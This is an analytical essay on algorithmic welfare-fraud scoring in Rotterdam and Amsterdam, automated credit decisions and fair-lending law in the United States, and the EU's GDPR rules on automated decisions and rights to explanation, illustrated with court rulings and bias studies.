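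### Rotterdam's model from the inside

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting company Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Officials investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

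Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It had 500 trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was trained on data about people the city had already investigated.

In *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (2023), Braun, Constantaras and colleagues reconstructed how Rotterdam's welfare risk-scoring model worked for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. They spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included the real records, without names, in the code of charts it sent them.

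The journalists ran two kinds of test. In the first, they scored the real records and compared groups, counting a person as flagged if the score was in the top 10 percent. In the second, they scored two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, so any gap came from gender itself. They repeated this test for the other inputs.

Setting everyone's Dutch to poor made the model flag about 2.2 times as many people as setting it to good. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score. Parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7, but having one child raised the figure by only 9 percent with everything else held constant, so most of the gap came from other traits that parents tend to share. An invented profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

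Some results would have surprised a lawyer reading the list of inputs. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores. Being a woman raised the score by almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 when nothing else changed, but the actual gap between women and men was only about 0.01 because other characteristics partly offset the effect.

The data on young people was especially poor. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, so on a simple reading the model would have found one in about 32 percent of the people it selected, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong.

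Braun and colleagues did not have investigation results for each group, so they could show that the model rated some groups as higher risk than others, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. Their data also covered only the training records, not the whole welfare population, and only one version of a model that the city retrained every year.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. Its code included a script for detecting disparate impact. The city said it had never used the script, but also that similar internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. The city had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. By then outside auditors had warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

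### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer review so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics review.

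The designers knew that the remaining inputs might still act as proxies for nationality, so they tested for this. They first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants.

There are several ways to measure fairness, and the original model's results depended on the choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
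|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the others deserved investigation. When groups differ in this way, making a model fairer by one measure generally makes it less fair by another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent worse off, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those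 with a Western one.

Under the caseworkers' manual process, non-Dutch applicants appeared less likely than Dutch ones to face a wrongful investigation, and women more likely than men. The model had learned from past investigations but treated non-Dutch applicants worse than the caseworkers did.

The city then reweighted the training data so that some records counted for more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less to the opposite combinations. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

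From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences, and the bias reversed. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city also investigated more people, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November it announced that it was abandoning the project.

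Part of the failure probably arose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for real applicants. Officials had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the direction of the bias changed, though chance may have played some part in a three-month pilot. The journalists depended on the city to run their tests and return totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

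### What the documents could reveal

Rotterdam's list of inputs was enough to make a sound forecast about the legality of its model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin, and the Dutch Court of Audit identified fluency in Dutch as a variable that might cause unwanted discrimination. Neither conclusion required running the model. A lawyer could also have predicted problems from the fact that the model was trained on past investigations. No such analysis was possible for SyRI because outsiders never got its list of inputs.

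The documents were less useful for predicting what happened in Amsterdam. Smart Check would probably have answered the Hague judges' main complaint, since the city could explain its inputs and method and released its code. A lawyer who expected proxies for nationality to harm migrants would have been right about the first version but wrong about the one Amsterdam used on real applicants. This reversal showed up only in the live pilot, not in the rechecks of old applications, and the city could look for it because it had decided beforehand which errors to count for which groups.

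Critics had also objected to Smart Check in principle. According to an MIT Technology Review article republished by 1619 Education, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart saw a threat to welfare recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could fix. One failed pilot cannot prove this, because a different cut-off or more representative data might have produced a better model. But his objection did not depend on the error rates, and the pilot's effect on applicants supports it. An investigator could demand bank statements from people whom Smart Check flagged, summon them to meetings or visit their homes. Finding out that it did not work therefore exposed the applicants it wrongly flagged that summer to these measures.

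## Automated credit denials in the United States

Between 2014 and 2016, several legal scholars warned that automated credit scoring would be secret, unreliable and discriminatory, and that existing law could do little about it. Later evidence largely supports them on secrecy but is mixed on discrimination. Amsterdam could check its welfare model for bias because it knew which applicants were Dutch, but American lenders mostly can't directly check credit card or student loan decisions for racial bias, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask applicants their race. Lenders do have to report race for mortgages, and economists who used those records found causes of racial disparities that the legal scholars had mostly overlooked.

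### From a credit file to a denial

A lender usually starts with a credit report, a record of a person's loans, balances and missed payments compiled by a company called a credit bureau. The lender adds the income and debts that the applicant declares. A model fitted to data on past borrowers then estimates the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender denies credit if that probability is above a cut-off.

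A lender's cut-off depends on how much it earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. Suppose it earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $850 on each default. It breaks even if 15 of 100 borrowers default, because 85 × $150 and 15 × $850 both come to $12,750. It therefore turns away anyone whose estimated risk of default is over 15 percent.

A traditional scorecard adds points for each fact in the file. Machine learning models can also use combinations of facts, and they can use data that older models ignore. Knight (2024), in a law review note, gives this as their main appeal to lenders. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, mention lenders that look at what people buy, how fast they scroll through a web page and how many friends they have on social media.

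### What a lender owes a rejected applicant

Two federal statutes matter most. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and lets consumers inspect their files and dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status, religion, national origin, age or receipt of public assistance.

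Until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, covered disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. If an applicant showed that a policy disadvantaged a protected group, the lender could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need. Even then, the applicant could win by showing that another policy would have met the same need with less harm.

An adverse action notice is the lender's statement of reasons for a denial. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, the lender must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender that used a credit report must also name the bureau and explain the right to dispute mistakes. A notice can help applicants find errors in their records and see what to improve, and it can make it harder for a lender to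 hide a forbidden reason.

Machine learning makes the main reason for a denial harder to identify. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk at 20 percent because they have both high card balances and a file less than two years old, and removing either factor would lower the estimate to 8 percent. Paying down the cards or waiting for the file to age would be enough for approval under the 15 percent cut-off. "High balances" and "short credit history" are both true, but the one that appears first on the notice depends on how the lender ranks the factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, told lenders in 2022 that they must give specific reasons even when their models are complicated. In 2023 it added that they could not just pick the closest reason on its sample form.

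An accurate reason can also be useless to the applicant. Someone denied a loan for scrolling too quickly would learn little from being told so. Kesari and Verstraete note that it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards, for example that fast scrollers are careless about contracts. They want regulators to test whether such data predicts repayment, because a plausible explanation is weak evidence that it does.

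### Three forecasts

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended Citron's earlier argument about government software to private credit scores. They acknowledged that constitutional due process does not bind private scoring companies, but thought its values should apply anyway. They identified three problems: secrecy, arbitrary results and disparate impact. The formulas were trade secrets, so even regulators could not audit them. The disclosures federal law required, such as "too many revolving accounts", told people little, because the same remark could apply to someone with an excellent score.

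Citron and Pasquale's evidence that credit scores are arbitrary is weaker than it looks. In a study of 500,000 files, 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points among the three national bureaus. Citron and Pasquale blamed the scoring systems, but they noted in a footnote that 70 percent of the variation remained after the bureaus adopted their jointly developed scoring system, VantageScore. Most of the variation therefore probably came from differences in the bureaus' files on the same consumer.

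They also expected scoring to reproduce discrimination, for instance by marking down people in low-paid occupations where minorities are over-represented, but conceded that nobody could be sure without seeing the code. The remedies they proposed included giving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, full access to scoring systems so it could test them, and licensing and auditing scores used in sensitive settings. They found few lawsuits under the 1974 Act, presumably because a case usually costs more than the applicant stands to win.

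*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is mainly about hiring, but its account of how a model comes to discriminate also fits lending. The definition of a good borrower may favour one group. The training data may record past prejudice or leave people out. The inputs may describe some groups more crudely than others, or a neutral input such as a postcode may stand in for race. A lender could also use the model to disguise deliberate discrimination.

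They predicted that disparate impact law would struggle with all but the last of these, and that even deliberate discrimination would be hard to prove. An employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it predicts performance on the job. Data mining looks for whatever is predictive, so this defence would be available for nearly every model. The plaintiff would then have to propose a less harmful alternative without the company's data. This last step may be easier than they thought. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Barocas co-wrote with Emily Black and others, argues that many models can usually do a job about equally well, so a company that looks for a less discriminatory one will often find it.

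In *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data*, also from 2016, Hurley and Adebayo combined law with data science. They warned about bad data, neutral inputs that act as proxies for race or sex, and "creditworthiness by association", in which a person's family, religion or friends affect the score. They feared that payday lenders would use the same tools to find the most vulnerable customers. Like Citron and Pasquale, they concluded that existing law was inadequate and proposed new legislation.

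### The Apple Card complaint

The best-known test of these fears began on Twitter in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur complained that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap with his wife. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. Customer service could not explain the original difference, and people blamed a biased algorithm.

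The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, which estimated how far outcomes for women and men differed when other recorded factors, such as income and debt, were the same. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the investigators found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for every person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

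The allegation of sex discrimination therefore counts as a false alarm. Customers made it, not legal scholars, but the scholars' warnings about proxies had led people to expect this kind of case.

The method could not detect every kind of unfairness. If a couple puts the mortgage in the husband's name, the wife's credit file is thinner. Comparing her with men whose files are equally thin shows equal treatment, although her thin file may result from how couples have traditionally arranged their money. The regulator wrote that lawful credit factors can carry past discrimination into present scores. It published no estimates from the regression, so outsiders can't tell how small a gap the analysis would have detected.

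Citron and Pasquale were right about how secrecy would affect customers. New York's regulator noted that lenders had to give reasons only for denials, so a woman who was offered a very low limit had no right to an explanation. Their claim that regulators could not audit scores was about FICO and the credit bureaus, so New York's review of Goldman Sachs does not settle it. In 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs started giving some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had their cards by March 2021.

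Goldman Sachs also tried the sort of data that worried Hurley and Adebayo. It offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance, with credit limits of up to $2,500, based on their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file. The bank dropped the programme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

Federal regulators penalised both companies in October 2024, but for other failures. The CFPB found that Apple had not passed on tens of thousands of customers' disputes about card transactions, and that Goldman Sachs had mishandled many of those it did receive. The bank had gone ahead with the launch despite warnings that the dispute system was not ready. Some customers had also wrongly expected interest-free instalments on Apple devices. Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty, and Goldman Sachs a $45 million penalty and at least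 $19.8 million to customers.

None of the three articles had predicted this harm, which affected people who already had the card and arose from forms and messages that got lost between two companies. New York's investigators had come closer in 2021, when they noted that internal deadlines and pressure to launch had made the customer service problems worse.

### A school's default rate as a proxy

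The 2025 case against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans, fits the forecasts much better. Massachusetts's attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Someone with a good income and a clean record could score worse because former students of the same college had defaulted. This is close to what Hurley and Adebayo meant by "creditworthiness by association."

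The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained one of them on its staff's inconsistent past decisions, and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for denial. Earnest paid $2.5 million in July 2025 and agreed to test and monitor its models. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations, so the case is only moderate evidence that disparate impact law can reach a predictive model. Barocas and Selbst had expected a model's accuracy to be a strong defence, but the case settled without anyone having to argue it.

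Another allegation was that a rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. A lawyer could have spotted this problem by reading the rule, without any theory of data mining.

The CFPB had given a narrower warning about the problem 13 years earlier, in a 2012 report on private student loans. It pointed out that using colleges' default rates could reduce minority students' access to credit and raise what they paid. This warning deserves more recognition than the general articles because it identified the input, the mechanism and the people affected, so a lender would have known which variable to check.

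### What the mortgage records showed

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, presents a way to separate discrimination from credit risk. Many American lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that take over the risk of default for a fee. The fee depends on a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the home. Two borrowers in the same cell cost the lender the same in credit risk, so a difference in their interest rates must come from something else.

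In the 2019 version of the paper, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. Fintech lenders, which take applications and set prices largely by software, had gaps about 40 percent smaller than those of face-to-face lenders.

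That comparison was less favourable to the software in the version published in 2022. For mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fintech lenders' gaps were about the same as other lenders'. They were smaller only for some loans insured by another federal programme. The estimated total cost to minority borrowers also fell, from $765 million a year to just over $450 million.

The researchers attributed the gap to lenders charging more where borrowers have fewer alternatives or are less likely to shop around. A model that learns who accepts a high price could produce this gap even with perfectly accurate data. The legal articles had concentrated on whether scores misjudge risk, but this kind of pricing has nothing to do with risk. Legal challenges to it also avoid the main obstacle that Barocas and Selbst foresaw, because a lender can't easily defend a price as a measure of creditworthiness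 when somebody else bears the risk of default.

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, examines what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced a conventional statistical model with machine learning. The researchers fitted both kinds of model to millions of American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and compared their predictions of default. Machine learning was more accurate overall, but it was more likely to lower the estimated risk of White and Asian borrowers than that of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

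They then asked whether the newer model had worked out people's race from other data, the proxy problem lawyers feared. They compared the accuracy gained by giving the simpler model race directly with the accuracy gained from the newer model's greater flexibility. Working out race accounted for at most around 8 percent of the improvement. Most of it came from the model fitting more complicated relationships between ordinary variables such as income and credit score. Removing proxies would therefore leave most of the unequal effect in place. In their simulated market, machine learning slightly narrowed the gap in approvals but widened the gap in interest rates. The simulation shows what a change of model would tend to do, not what any lender did.

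### How a thin file causes wrongful denials

In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson used credit records for about 50 million people and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent less accurate at predicting default for minority and low-income consumers. Most of the difference came from thin credit files, which held too little information, rather than from a badly fitted model. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would close about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

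An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The lender applies the 15 percent cut-off to everyone and does not know which group an applicant belongs to. The groups differ only in their credit files. One group has long files, which correctly indicate whether an applicant would repay 90 percent of the time, and the other has thin files, which do so 70 percent of the time.

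| | Group with long files | Group with thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose file looks good | 740 | 620 |
| Share of them who would default | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Applicants whose file looks bad | 260 | 380 |
| Share of them who would default | 69% | 37% |
| People who would repay but are denied | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

The lender approves the good-looking files in both groups and denies the bad-looking ones, because only the bad-looking files have an estimated default risk above 15 percent. Its estimates are correct for every category and it treats identical files identically, yet it is three times as likely to deny reliable borrowers in the second group as in the first.

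Poor information hurts people most when lenders are strict. A lender that rejects anyone with a default risk above 8 percent would reject the whole second group, including all 800 people who would have repaid, because even those with good-looking files have a 9.7 percent risk. A lender with a 40 percent cut-off would accept the whole group.

The New York report describes one way credit files become uninformative. Payday lenders do not typically tell the credit bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. Members of minority communities are more likely to depend on these lenders because they have less access to banks.

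Barocas and Selbst had anticipated part of this when they wrote that crude inputs could make predictions less accurate for some groups, and Hurley and Adebayo had also worried about inaccurate data. But most of the legal debate was about secret formulas and hidden proxies, and neither publishing the formula nor deleting the proxies would help anyone in the example. A better notice would not help either, because "insufficient credit history" would be an accurate reason for many of these denials and the applicants would still have been wrongly denied.

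### Disparate impact after 2025

Barocas and Selbst expected disparate impact law to fail because courts would accept accuracy as a defence. Instead, federal agencies largely abandoned the law. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they could. The CFPB proposed a matching change to its credit rules on November 13, 2025 and issued the final version on April 22, 2026, according to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026.

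The new Regulation B contains no disparate impact test. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the 1974 Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and that this phrase does not refer to a policy's effects. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) explains that the Bureau also relied on the fact that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate impact claims under every antidiscrimination law. However, the earlier regulation had recognised such claims for decades, and in 2015 the Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that covers mortgages. The Court has never decided whether the 1974 Act allows them.

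The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and the three changes do not affect the adverse action notice. The statute itself requires creditors to give reasons, so that duty does not depend on the 2022 and 2023 guidance, which an agency can withdraw much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once.

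Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, calls the matter unclear. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court in that state to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

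A lender that uses a college's default rate faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2012, when the CFPB warned about using that rate. It could still face action by a state attorney general, as Earnest did, because the federal rule does not repeal state law.

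## Credit scoring and the European rule on automated decisions

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for a denial, while European Union law starts by giving people a right not to face certain automated decisions at all. For years, lawyers disagreed about which decisions this right covers and whether anyone has to explain them. Most of their predictions were about the legal meaning of a few words, so they are unusually easy to check against two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The best-known prediction, that nobody has a right to an explanation of an individual decision, was wrong. Other lawyers correctly saw that credit agencies might escape the rule, a gap the Court then closed.

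### Article 22 and the words it turns on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, applies only under three conditions. There must be a "decision". It must rest "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). It must also have legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

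A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can state their view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

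The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained nearly the same right as the GDPR and named creditworthiness as one of the things a computer should not judge alone. That right led to few court cases, partly because it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a limit that seemed easy to get around. The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word had long raised concern, since a company might avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposed.

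Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar based in Norway, argued in *Minding the Machine* (2001) that a decision is still automated if the person who formally takes it does not actively assess the computer's result. The EU's data protection authorities adopted a similar position in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, human review had to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision.

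### Two companies and no automated decision

Credit scoring raised a problem that a stricter reading of "solely" could not fix. A German bank often asks SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency, for a score estimating how likely an applicant is to repay. SCHUFA compares the applicant with people who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. The bank then approves or refuses the loan.

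Rejected applicants could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would reply that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The bank could reply that an employee had made it. Even if the bank admitted that its software had refused the loan automatically, it could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely accepted SCHUFA's position in January 2014. A woman had failed to get car finance because SCHUFA had passed on incorrect information, and she wanted to know how it scored her. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it had used, but not how it weighted the data or which groups it compared her with, because these were trade secrets. The court also held that scoring led to an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score alone. If a human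 still had to make the final decision, the score was just preparation for it.

Binns and Veale described the general problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article about decisions made in several stages. They pointed out that it can be unclear which stage is "the decision", and that an automated early stage can rule out some outcomes before a human gets involved. This was a good forecast because it identified how the safeguard would fail, though they were less certain what the courts would do.

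### SCHUFA: the score is the decision

The case that settled the point began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. She complained in October 2018 to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

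In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

The judges found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the term includes measures that significantly affect a person, so it is broad enough to cover a calculated probability. The scoring was plainly automated profiling. The score significantly affected applicants because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

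The Court reasoned that SCHUFA must also be making a decision, because otherwise it would not have to tell applicants about the logic of its scoring, and the bank would have to give them information that it did not have. The Court also settled an older dispute by holding that Article 22 is a ban, as the data protection authorities had said in their guidelines, and not only a right that people have to invoke. A company can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

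A lawyer who relied on the German Federal Court of Justice's 2014 ruling would have made the wrong forecast, because that court treated the bank as making the decision, whereas the CJEU attributed it to the credit agency. The CJEU therefore never had to say how much work a clerk must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, a question that had worried lawyers since the 1990s. The question still matters for a bank that calculates its own scores and has staff approve the refusals. The CJEU's argument about a gap in legal protection does not apply there, because the bank has all the information.

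"Draws strongly" is also vague. Suppose the same agency gives low scores to 200 applicants at each of two banks. One bank refuses 196 of them. The other also looks at payslips and account history, and refuses 110. The agency has almost certainly made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants, but it is unclear whether it has done so for the second bank's, even though it did the same calculation for both. Whether an agency complies with Article 22 now depends partly on how its customers behave.

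The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether a provision of German data protection law authorised it. The court seriously doubted that it did, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The German government drafted a new provision in 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election.

### The argument about a right to an explanation

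In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman, who worked on machine learning, wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". Many researchers and journalists repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, disputed it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017).

They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, for example that it considers income and missed payments, from an explanation of why it reached a particular result, for example that it refused someone because of two missed payments in March. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the first kind of explanation.

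They based their case on the text. Article 22 lists the safeguards a person can demand, and an explanation is not among them. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding part, so its absence looked deliberate. Companies must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect the data. No decision exists at that point, so the information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they inferred that it gave people the same information. They accepted that courts might one day read a fuller right into the safeguards, and urged lawmakers to write one into law.

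Selbst and Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person who receives it, and that at a minimum it should let people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They compared the German, French and Dutch wording, which also suggested that "meaningful" meant useful or informative.

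They also doubted that one could separate a system from its decisions. Suppose a scorecard starts everyone at 50 points, takes off 20 for a recent change of address and refuses anyone below 45. Applicants who know these rules and their own address history know exactly why they were refused. The argument is persuasive for simple scorecards but weaker for a model with hundreds of inputs, because a company will describe such a model in a few paragraphs, which will not tell applicants why they were refused.

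Malgieri and Comandé took a similar view to Selbst and Powles, and wrote of a right to "legibility". In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale accepted that there were strong doubts about whether a right to explanation existed, but argued that it would not help much anyway, since few people have the time or expertise to use an explanation.

### A good score and a refused phone contract

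The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency appealed, citing trade secrets. It had told her only that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data.

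In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, found that the agency had done its duty. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and a list of other people's scores. The judges also noticed that the score she had received showed very good credit. The agency seemed to have sent her a different assessment from the one that had lost her the contract.

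The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the process works and of the result in their own case. The information is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do without knowing the reasons. The credit agency had to explain the procedure it "actually applied", including why the real result differed from the one it had reported.

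A company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because a complicated formula explains little to most people. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims some of the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing.

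Wachter and colleagues had therefore predicted the law incorrectly. The Court placed the right to an explanation in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had, using much the same argument about purpose and also comparing language versions. It relied on the preamble and did not discuss the wording that the lawmakers had dropped. The 2017 paper was still a reasonable reading of the text. Wachter and colleagues also correctly argued that the right depends on Article 22, so a company can still try to avoid it by showing that a human made the decision.

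Wachter and Mittelstadt came closer to the eventual answer in another paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, written with Chris Russell. They proposed telling rejected applicants what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income, and presented this as good practice beyond what the GDPR required. The CJEU has since named this kind of explanation as one that could satisfy the law.

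The German court's 2014 ruling still holds in part, because a credit agency can usually keep its formula from the public, but the agency can no longer decide for itself that everything about the weighting is secret.

Edwards and Veale's doubts about the remedy look better founded after this case than they did in 2017. CK won a final judgment in 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month, and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. The 2017 debate was mostly about whether companies had to explain their decisions, and much less about what would happen if an explanation was false.

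### What caused the refusals

A Finnish case shows that explaining a credit decision can reveal discrimination. In 2015 a man tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender refused him without looking at his income, although he had no record of missed payments. Its scoring system awarded points based on gender, first language, age and place of residence. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It ordered the lender to stop using the method and threatened it with a €100,000 fine.

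The tribunal decided the case under discrimination law, not the rule on automated decisions, two months before the GDPR took effect. As with Rotterdam's welfare model, a lawyer could have found the problem by reading the list of inputs. The tribunal did not accept group statistics, even if accurate, as a substitute for assessing the individual. A what-if explanation of the kind the CJEU later described would have shown that the result would have been different if the man had been a woman, which would have made the discrimination obvious.

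In Germany, two regulators fined companies for failing to explain refusals. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023. The bank's software had rejected a customer's online application for a credit card, although he had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him general remarks about scoring and would not say what had counted against him. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering several customers with good credit who asked why its software had rejected their card applications.

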